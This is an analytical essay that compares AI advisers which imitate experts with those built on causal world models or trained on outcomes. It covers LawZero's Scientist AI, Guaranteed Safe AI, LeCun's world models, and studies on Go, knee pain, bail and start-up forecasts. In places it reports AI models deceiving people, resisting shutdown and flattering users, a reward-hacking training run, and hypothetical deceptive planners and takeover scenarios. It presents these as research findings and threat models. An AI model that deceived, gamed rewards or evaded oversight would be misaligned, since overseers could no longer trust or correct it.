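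Without such outside help, the copy cannot find the error, because experts' answers look the same whether they agree on a truth or on a mistake. If the treatment really were useless for mild cases at a second hospital, but the doctors there made exactly the same choices, a copy trained on their decisions would be identical to the first. The hospitals would differ only in what happened to the patients, which neither copy was trained on.

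## The case for an explicit causal model of the world

A model could avoid the doctors' shared mistake if it tried to explain their decisions rather than copy them. It could estimate from the records how patients with mild cases fare with and without treatment, and form a theory of why the doctors rarely treat them.

The most detailed proposal for advice based on such a model is Scientist AI, from LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out its formal design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want advice to be honest as well as accurate. They think training on human writing and then on human approval gives AI models goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation or pleasing the user, and that a model with goals may slant its answers to serve them. They call this implicit agency.

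### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

Building Scientist AI starts with rewriting its training data so that every record is true, even if the original text was false, a step LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, proven statements and the output of executed programs go in as plain facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of who or what said something, what was said and when. For example, "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false.

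In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. A contextualized dataset records only that the FAQ included this claim in 2025. The model separately assigns a probability that the claim is true.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a hypothetical in which someone floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, and every further copy would make that behaviour harder to remove. A model trained on contextualized data would just learn more about the people who write such things.

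Bayes' rule shows when this works. For a single post,

odds of a flat Earth after the post = odds before × P(post | flat) / P(post | round).

If flat-Earthers would write the same posts whatever the Earth's shape, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a billion posts shouldn't change the odds that the Earth is flat. But suppose the model treats the posts as independent evidence, each 1% more likely if the Earth is flat. Starting from odds of a million to one against a flat Earth, 2,000 posts would bring the model to about 440 to 1 in favour. Attaching a source to each claim doesn't prevent this error unless the model also infers that the posts have a common cause. Each record includes the author, venue and date to help with that inference.

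The same calculation applies to experts. A thousand doctors who learned a rule from one textbook provide little more evidence than the textbook alone. But if no measurement contradicts the rule, the most likely explanation of their agreement may still be that they are right. Contextualization would then make the model less confident than a model that imitates the doctors, without giving it any new information about whether the rule is true.

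Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm. The program that does it will have to decide, for huge amounts of text, which records to treat as fact. Bengio and colleagues want it to be conservative, so that even a scientific theory counts as a communication act when it reaches the model through someone's writing. This keeps out false "facts", but outside mathematics and laboratory science it leaves the model few plain facts to learn from.

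### Inferring facts that nobody recorded

The core of Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor. Given a statement y and some context x, it estimates

P(y | x, training data).

This is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating broad prior beliefs on the data. The prior beliefs are about structural causal models of the world, which can be any computer program, and shorter programs get more weight. Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly, so the Predictor approximates it.

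A second network, the Explainer, generates hidden statements that could account for the data. For each record that an author wrote X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible causes. It can add others, such as "the author wanted to sell something". The Predictor gives each cause a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities so that the causes together explain the records well. This trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in subjects that have no verified facts.

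Suppose someone asks whether a patient will recover after taking a new drug, and the Explainer proposes the hidden statement "the drug blocks the infection". If the Predictor gives this statement a 70% chance of being true, and recovery an 80% chance if it is true and 40% if it is false, the probability of recovery is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. The real system would average over several sets of such statements and could show them to the user, though users may not be able to judge them. Most of the causal model would stay implicit in the Predictor, and the Explainer would write out only the parts relevant to the question. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a full causal world model as the eventual aim.

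Training might instead favour theories about what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues assume that it won't, because facts give shorter explanations. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact explains hospital records, safety labels and news reports in many languages, whereas a theory only about what people say would need a separate reason for each. The assumption is plausible for chemistry but less so for subjects in which writers mostly repeat each other and few people check the claims. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a premise that developers should test.

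The words "X is true" could also come to mean something else inside the model, such as "reliable-sounding sources say X". The Predictor would then be a human simulator that appears to state facts. Bengio (2025) named this drift in meaning in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* when a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hard. He had arguments that it wouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out. One test Bengio and colleagues suggest is whether paraphrasing or translating a question changes the answer.

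The "ELK" in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect the knowledge stored in it. Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's answers might omit some of this knowledge, but people could trust any answer it gave with near certainty. Few questions about future harm have a certain answer, so he would reword them. For example, a user would ask whether the probability that a dam will fail lies between 0.90 and 0.95, which is itself either true or false, rather than whether the dam will fail. However, this probability is the one that the prior and the data support, and it can be far from the dam's real chance of failing.

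### Training without a stake in the outcome

A developer might release several versions of a forecaster and keep the one that makes the smallest errors. If forecasts influence events, this favours a version that nudges people into predictable behaviour, even though nobody intended it to. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this pressure. It uses a fixed dataset and prior, and it must not reward, rank or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers can record the effects of past answers and include them in a later training run, but only as ordinary data. The Predictor still learns to predict the effects of actions, including its own answers.

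The formal version requires training to treat equally likely futures alike. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves along a line one step at a time, and the forecast of its next step affects which way it goes. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant Predictor that pushes the marker to the right at −3 must push it equally hard to the left at +3. Steering the marker to +5 from anywhere would require pushing right at both positions, so an invariant Predictor cannot do this. It could still steer the marker to zero, the centre of the symmetry, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They apply the requirement to the training process, not to each intermediate Predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors anyway.

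The system checks the consequences of an answer only when it is about to release it. A guardrail then compares the Predictor's estimate of the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released with its estimate if the answer is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more, the system withholds it. For example, going from a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm to 3 in 1,000 roughly triples the odds, which adds about 1.1 to their natural logarithm. A limit of 0.7, roughly a doubling of the odds, would block that answer. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is doubtful when a doctor needs advice in an emergency.

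### What the safety theorem bounds

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues fix a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers raise the log-odds of that harm above a chosen limit even after the guardrail has filtered them. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training loss, a measure of how far a Predictor is from the posterior overall. The theorem states that at every step of training,

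P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem assumes that C has a limit, and with that assumption the proof takes a few lines. Showing that the two numbers are small is harder, and the paper measures neither. R is particularly difficult to measure because random networks almost never predict well, so a sample would contain hardly any in the bands where a useful Predictor would be.

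The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a guardrail watches a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. In practice the mistakes would probably be far from independent. A Predictor that misses the danger in one manipulative reply is likely to miss it in thousands of similar ones, so a single misconception could cause many of the mistakes.

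The argument for a small C is that nothing in the training points towards harm. In his talk, Bengio compared a harmful plan to a winning strategy in Go. If one move in 100 is good at each of 100 turns, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ probability of choosing a good move every time. Go programs routinely find such sequences because their training rewards winning. Without a comparable reward for harm, training could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link between danger and the features it does reward, and the theorem cannot rule out such a link.

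Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious text or the safety of agents that use the Predictor as a component. So when LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, "safety" can only mean safety from hidden goals.

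The paper contains no experiments. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will first serve as guardrails that check the actions of other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini.

### Proofs in place of probabilities

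Scientist AI's guardrail relies on an estimated probability. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others proposed in 2024, aims for a proof, or at least a verifiable bound. It combines a mathematical world model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects of an AI system's actions. A verifier must then produce an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

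Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model consists of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar, with ranges to allow for differences between patients. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below a certain level. The verifier has to prove that no combination of meals and doses that the model allows would break this rule. Such a proof covers countless situations that nobody has tested. But if a fever changes how the patient responds to insulin and the equations leave fever out, the patient is still in danger even though the proof is valid.

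Engineers have used similar proofs for narrow systems such as aircraft collision-avoidance software. A proof for general advice on medicine or economic policy would need a world model that includes people and institutions, and a sufficiently precise definition of harm. LawZero's design gives up the proof so that its model can handle statements in ordinary language. Guaranteed Safe AI is still a research framework, and no one can consult it for advice yet.

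### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun wants causal world models mainly because he thinks they would make AI more capable. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he suggests that scientists could run virtual experiments on such a model, or search it for a series of actions that would produce a result they want.

LeCun, now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, argues that a world model must leave out most of the detail in the data it receives. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Scientists deal with the same problem by choosing a description that leaves out what they can't predict. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas without describing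 the positions of individual molecules.

His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a method for learning such descriptions. An encoder network turns each observation into a simplified representation, and another network makes predictions in terms of these representations. But the encoder can make prediction trivially easy by giving the same output for every observation, a failure researchers call collapse.

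LeCun and LawZero agree that a model should learn how the world behaves and what interventions would do. LawZero wants the relevant causes stated in words, but LeCun accepts a fitted function. He expects some of the most useful models to predict the behaviour of cells or complex materials accurately without explaining it. He also wants to use world models to plan towards goals, whereas LawZero would confine such planning to separate code that people can audit.

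LeCun objects that a pure language model produces one word after another without searching for the best answer. This objection applies to fewer systems than it used to, since leading models now reason at length and often compare many candidate answers, a method he considers primitive. He also objects that experts can't write answers to every question. Training on their answers covers the common questions but not the endless unusual ones, and he argues that a system with a model of how the world works could use it to plan in unfamiliar situations. His own programme is at the research stage, and he says the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs.

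### Would a faithful copy of people be safe?

Bengio and colleagues also object to imitation on safety grounds. People write to persuade, compete and protect themselves, so a model that learns to imitate their writing may pick up the same drives. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that training an assistant to please people teaches it to choose answers for their effects, which leads to flattery. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deceived people or resisted shutdown. But leading models learn from rewards as well as from human text, so these experiments don't show how much of this behaviour comes from imitation.

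Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, has also defended imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would let everyone die. They argue that an AI system that seized control and then allowed human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, and that training pushes imitators towards accuracy. They then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway.

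Some of these arguments involve a planner that forms inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, and that a planner making those choices would try to take over the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this planner has only ever affected the computation it is part of. A theory in which its actions have no other effects fits all its experience and is simpler than one in which they do, so the planner would have no reason to try to affect the outside world. Yudkowsky later argued that a model that can simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that producing a plan is different from carrying it out, and that the imitator only needs to simulate the rather lazy planning that people do.

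In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility of a planner that behaves well during training to protect its own goals, then pursues them after release. Cohen and Hutter think that imitation training would gradually remove such a planner. During training, its only useful job is to approve the output of the part of the network that works out what a human would do, and a component that always answered "yes" would do that job equally well. They admit that this argument depends on the design of the network and is not conclusive.

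Other arguments suppose that the imitator misinterprets its data. Paul Christiano imagined an imitator that gives weight to the theory that its data come from intelligent beings elsewhere, who are broadcasting human-like behaviour and will insert well-timed errors for their own purposes. Cohen and Hutter consider this more complicated than the theory that the data come directly from the kind of world those beings would be copying. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this as well as possible" may describe some human actions more simply than "achieve this as a human would". But the imitator has to fit all its data, and no human has ever taken over the world to ensure that they achieved a goal. In a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, a model comes to see itself as a superintelligent character and acts out the plot. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe a takeover but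 cannot supply a plan that would work, so an imitator of that author couldn't either.

Cohen and Hutter make a good case that imitation is unlikely to cause extinction, but this does not address much of LawZero's worry. People flatter, lie and try to stay alive, so a perfect copy of people would do the same. An AI adviser trained on experts might also learn to be vague wherever the experts feared blame. Cohen and Hutter's argument also assumes that the system stays close to human behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a model that gives the answer most experts would give, but less so for thousands of fast copies working together, as in iterated amplification, because no person has ever had such a workforce. They also regard systems trained to plan over the long term as a serious danger, so their defence of imitation does not cover a language model that is later trained that way.

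### Wrong models and forecasts that change events

An explicit causal model can do more harm than a copy when the model is wrong. If the invented hospital's data lacked the severity column, a causal model that assumes the doctors chose at random would attribute the difference in raw survival rates, 67% with treatment and 80% without, to the treatment. It would then recommend treating nobody, which would save fewer patients than the copy's coin toss.

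The Bayesian solution is to consider several causal models and weight each by its probability. Suppose the Predictor gives a 50% chance to the theory that the doctors chose whom to treat at random, in which case treatment lowers survival from 80% to 67%. It gives the other 50% to the theory that they mostly treated sicker patients, and that treatment raises survival from 65% to 77.5%. Its overall estimate of survival is then (67 + 77.5) / 2 = 72.25% with treatment and (80 + 65) / 2 = 72.5% without. These estimates are so close that an honest adviser would say it doesn't know whether treatment helps.

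This protects patients only if the model gives substantial weight to the right theory. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior includes at least one correct causal model, and they defend this assumption by allowing programs of any length. But a correct program might still get almost no weight if it is long and the data are sparse. The safety theorem offers no protection in that case, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimates rather than by actual outcomes.

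Forecasts can also change the events they describe, so Scientist AI treats its own answer as an intervention. The Predictor estimates how likely an event would be if the system released a certain figure, and the surrounding code looks for a figure that would still be correct after its release. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5% after any forecast below 50%, and 90% after any forecast of 50% or more. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so the code can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Bengio and colleagues would let it choose by explicit rules, which could favour the less harmful figure.

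Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people react to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which lowers the real chance to 10%, and crowd onto it when the forecast is lower, which raises the real chance to 90%. The best forecast is 50%, which is still wrong by 40 percentage points. Even finding that forecast requires accurately predicting the effects of forecasts that nobody has released, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

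Many systems may be too complicated to model well. LeCun says that describing a conversation with quantum physics would take an impossible number of measurements, so people use psychology instead. He wants a hierarchy of models in which higher levels drop detail in order to predict further ahead, but he leaves open how a system should pick the right level for a given problem. One of his examples is Shirley Ho's work at the Flatiron Institute, where a detailed simulation of a small cube of the early universe can train a network to predict what happens in the cube using much less computation. Researchers might then scale this up to the whole universe. This is possible because physicists already have the equations and can generate as many examples as they need. Nobody has equally good equations for a hospital or an economy, so a model of either has to learn largely from incomplete records.

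Bengio and colleagues say that where data or computing power runs short, their Predictor should report wide uncertainty and the system should withhold risky answers. The system's value as an adviser would depend on how often this happened. A patient who must choose a treatment today may get more help from a model that imitates a good doctor than from one that is correctly too uncertain to recommend anything.

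## Learning from experts' answers compared with learning from outcomes

An adviser can avoid its experts' shared mistakes without an explicit model of causes. The invented hospital could train an ordinary neural network on what happened to its patients instead of on what its doctors chose. Researchers have tried this in a few fields where they had both experts' answers and outcomes. The networks trained on outcomes mostly did better, but in the examples below only the Go researchers also trained a network to imitate human players for comparison. The others compared their networks with the experts themselves, and an imitator might also have beaten those experts by removing the noise in their judgments.

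### Go without human games

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program first trained to predict human experts' moves, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that they wanted a method for problems where human knowledge is unreliable, unavailable or too expensive.

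Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually finds a stronger move than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determine who won. The network then adjusts its weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

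The first term trains the network to predict outcomes by comparing the actual result, z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), with the network's forecast, v. The second trains it to imitate the search, which takes the expert's place. This term is a sum over the possible moves that compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's, π. The search improves as the network does. The third term penalizes large weights.

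For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the self-taught one on games between human amateurs, then tested both on professional games. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves and the self-taught one 49.0%. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. According to the paper's table of errors, the self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately (an error of 0.177 against 0.207), although Silver and colleagues report the opposite in the text.

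The network that matched professionals' moves more often was the weaker player. But it had learned from amateurs' games and never played against itself, so its defeat doesn't show that human games are a bad starting point. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, beat top professionals 60–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. Master also relied on hand-designed features, so that match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games either.

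AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, and came to prefer previously unknown variations. It could do this because it had the exact rules and could play 29 million games without harming anyone, whereas a hospital can't test treatments on patients by trial and error at that scale.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients, and most of the gap remains between patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, or it comes from something inside the knee that the grades don't measure.

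In a 2021 study, American researchers trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores from knee X-rays alone. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 patients for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 images from 1,295 others. If the pain came from outside the knee, the network's predictions should have explained little more of the gap than the radiologists' grades did.

| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network |
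|---|---|---|
| By race | 9% | 43% |
| By income | 16% | 32% |
| By education | 8% | 30% |

The racial gap was 10.6 points on the pain scale. Comparing patients with the same grade reduced it to 9.7 points, and comparing patients with the same network score reduced it to 6.1. A network trained to copy the grades would probably have explained little more than the grades themselves, because it would have learned to disregard anything the grades don't reflect. When the researchers sorted the network's scores into five levels, like the grades, the scores still explained more. This suggests that the network used new information in the images and that its advantage didn't come only from a finer scale.

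The network's results depended on which patients it was trained on as well as on the choice of target. When trained without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it was using. They estimate that choosing surgery candidates by its scores would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement from 11% to 22%. But they had no data on whether surgery would help these additional patients, and the network was trained to predict pain, not the effect of surgery.

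### Bail and the defendants judges never released

An American judge who sets bail has to predict what a defendant would do if released before trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Unlike the knee researchers, they were missing many of the outcomes, because court records show whether a released defendant came back to court but not what a detained defendant would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* names this difficulty and points out that the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

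A model trained on outcomes can underestimate risk when experts' decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty bring relatives who promise to get them to court, and 10% of this group would miss their trials if released. The other 50 come alone, and half of them would miss their trials if released. The judge notices the relatives and releases only the first group. The files don't mention relatives, so a model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for everyone. If the court followed this prediction and released all 100, 30% would miss their trials.

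Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each hears 1,000 cases:

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 104 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 the model rates riskiest | 800 | 80 |

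The third row assumes that 55 of the 100 defendants whom the model removed had missed court. The model then releases as many people as the strict judge, with 24 fewer missed appearances. Every outcome in the comparison is on record because the lenient judge released all these people. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction. Contraction can't show how the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved.

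In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, using the predictions to decide whom to release could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Cutting the jailing rate means releasing people whom judges had detained, so the 41.9% figure depends partly on estimates of outcomes nobody saw. Both figures measure improvement over the judges, and a model trained on the judges' own decisions might have achieved part of that improvement by being more consistent.

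The difficulty also arises outside bail decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as a core problem in testing AI wherever people currently make the decisions, because the test data come from the decisions that developers hope to improve. For instance, a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

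### Predicting which start-ups would raise money

Researchers can make sure they have outcomes to learn from by asking for forecasts of events whose results will soon be public. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the language models finished training, so the results could not have been in the training data. The forecasters read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and made their predictions over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the projects were still raising money.

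Each of nineteen language models compared every pair of projects twice and ranked the projects by the number of comparisons they won. The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
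|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The researchers scored the models on outcomes but hadn't trained them on outcomes of this kind. The models had learned mostly from text, which includes both people's opinions about products and reports of how products sold. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence that systems built largely by imitation can outperform people than that training on outcomes works better. Scoring on outcomes still matters because, as Csaszar and colleagues point out, a model's agreement with experts might only mean that they share biases. In earlier work, Csaszar and others had measured only such agreement, finding a correlation of 0.52 between a language model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists.

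The sample of thirty projects is small, and the best model's lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, did better than Claude Opus 4.1, probably owing more to chance than to any difference between the models. The investors were MBA students or recent graduates, though they had substantial experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking.

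Neither averages of several models' forecasts nor teams of people and models beat the best model alone. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) reports that adding human judgment lowered accuracy. Averaging may not have helped because the models made similar mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated at 0.81 to 0.90 with the rankings from the four leading GPT-5 versions.

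For a comparison with stronger human forecasters, Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and others, in which the combined forecasts of several language models rivalled those of elite human groups but did not clearly beat them. Those models were much weaker than today's. Csaszar told Smelser that business forecasting has no equivalent of the chess champion Garry Kasparov for a machine to beat. Without one, a win over three investors is weak evidence of how AI would do against the best human judges of start-ups.

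### Checked answers and demonstrations

Language models can also learn directly from outcomes when a program can check their work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that pass a test, such as giving the right answer to a maths problem or fixing a software bug. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that demonstrations teach a model the form of a good answer, while checked results teach it judgment. The book draws on Verma's own experiments, which used one or a few graphics processors.

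A common version of this training, called GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt is correct, the average is 1/8. The correct attempt is then 7/8 above average and each wrong one is 1/8 below, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, although it would have learned something from a single demonstration of the correct answer.

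Verma therefore recommends training on demonstrations first. In the experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model still couldn't learn from rewards how to fix bugs in whole software projects, so Verma turned to on-policy distillation, a form of imitation in which a small model makes its own attempts and learns to match a stronger model's word choices on them. Verma cites a report from Alibaba's Qwen team that the method reached a leading maths score with about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning needed.

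Verma also concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has and doesn't add new ones. That can't be true of outcome training in general, because AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became the strongest Go program of its time. But every game of Go has a winner, so even games between very weak players provide a useful training signal. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no such signal unless its developers provide easier problems or give credit for partial success. Experiments on a few processors can't show how far the largest laboratories have overcome this problem.

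Checked rewards can also train a model to do the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 training steps while the model's accuracy fell. Verma was rewarding several features of an answer at once, and the model learned to get reward without being right. Verma fixed this by making the rewards for other features depend on a correct answer.

Demonstrations fail for a different reason when nobody can perform the task reliably. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) studied three such robot tasks, including carrying a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any. Skilled remote operators succeeded in at most one attempt in ten, but they could immediately say what had gone wrong. A coding agent wrote rules that blocked or softened risky commands, such as tilting the plate too far, and revised them using recordings of successes and failures.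 With the rules in force, operators succeeded in 70–90% of attempts. Robots trained on the resulting data, with the same rules in force, succeeded in 60–70%. Training on both failed and successful attempts worked better than training on successes alone.

### When outcomes are the worse teacher

Even when outcomes are on record, each one may carry very little information. In the invented hospital, 95% of the 100 treated mild patients survived, compared with 90% of the 400 untreated ones. The standard error of that 5-point difference is

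√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 400) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. A real hospital with these figures couldn't rule out chance as the explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, it would need about 430 mild patients in each group. A doctor who has read a large trial can pass on its result in a single recommendation, so when data are scarce, a thousand informed answers may be worth more than a thousand outcomes.

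Delay makes the shortage of outcome data worse. Within weeks, Kickstarter announces how much a project has raised, but it may take years to find out whether the company behind it makes a profit. By the time a developer has enough ten-year results to train a medical model, doctors may have stopped using the treatment. Experts can at least give an opinion on a new treatment in its first week.

Expert judgment also affects outcomes. The cardiac-arrest patients' records, for example, partly reflect doctors' decisions to withdraw life support, so training on them doesn't remove the doctors' influence.

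The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of what matters. Money raised on Kickstarter shows what attracts backers, who may fund a worthless product because it has a good video. Judges may care about violent crime or racial inequality as well as the outcome an algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that their simulated policy could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Researchers can only make such a check for goals they have data on.

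### What experts know that no outcome records

Supporters of imitation can reply that experts' answers contain information missing from any record of outcomes. The judge who noticed the relatives in the courtroom knew something that wasn't in the files, and her decisions partly reflect it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes relying on experts only where they agree. If judges almost always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are hardly any outcomes for such people, but the judges' agreement is evidence that the risk is high. The developer adds these cases to the training data as though the feared outcome had happened, and uses real outcomes for the rest.

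This is reasonable if the judges are right. But if they share a prejudice against that kind of defendant, the method records the prejudice in the data as fact, in exactly the cases where no outcome could reveal the mistake. Releasing a few of these defendants at random would show whether the judges are right, but those released might do harm.

Some judgments have no outcome to learn from. For example, no later event can show whether an insult was bad enough to break a website's rules. *Judging facts, judging norms* found that people label the same material differently when asked a factual question about it than when asked whether it breaks a rule. A model that learns the facts from people and then applies the rule mechanically will therefore reach different verdicts than people would. According to the paper, courts already use predictions of reoffending to help decide bail, sentencing and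 probation. But a forecast that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing trial doesn't determine whether that chance justifies jail.

An adviser could learn to forecast from outcomes and learn from people how much risk is acceptable, but it couldn't easily learn the acceptable risk from past bail decisions. Suppose two judges each release a defendant whose real chance of missing trial is 40%. One knows the risk and thinks jail would still be unjust. The other believes the risk is 10% and would have ordered detention if she had known the truth. Both decisions would look the same in the training data. To tell them apart, the developer would have to ask each judge how likely she thinks the defendant is to miss trial and how much risk she would accept.

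## The economists' dispute over structural and reduced-form models

Suppose a court promised to release every defendant whom an algorithm rated low-risk. Lawyers would learn which details in a file lower the rating and make sure their clients' files contained them. The files would then predict less accurately who comes back to court, and no one could tell from records made before the promise how much less accurately.

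Economists face this problem whenever a government asks what a new policy will do, because people's responses to it can change the patterns a forecast relies on. Some economists build structural models, which describe the mechanism behind the data (what buyers want, what producers pay, what the law allows) in terms that should stay the same when policy changes. Others use what is loosely called a reduced-form approach, estimating relations directly without modelling the mechanism.

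### Autonomy

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the difficulty with the example of a car. Someone who tested a car on a flat, dry road could work out exactly how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. Knowing that relation would be enough for driving on that road, but it wouldn't explain how the engine works, and the relation might fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation more autonomous if it continues to hold under more changes elsewhere in the system.

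A relation with little autonomy can still hold for decades if the things it depends on don't change. Haavelmo noticed that data from such periods often fit a simpler relation than theory suggests, which tempts researchers to drop the parts of the theory that they will need when conditions change. He also thought that researchers couldn't identify the autonomous relations by purely analytical procedures and had to propose hypotheses about how the economy works.

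### A tax that nobody has tried

According to Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, the clearest case for structural models came from Jacob Marschak in 1953. Marschak considered a tax on a good that no government had taxed before. Let p be the price buyers pay, q the quantity sold and t the tax on each unit, so that sellers keep p − t:

demand: q = a − bp

supply: q = c + d(p − t)

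The numbers b and d measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Everything else that affects buyers, such as their incomes, goes into a, and everything else that affects sellers, such as the harvest, goes into c. Setting demand equal to supply gives

p = (a − c + dt) / (b + d),

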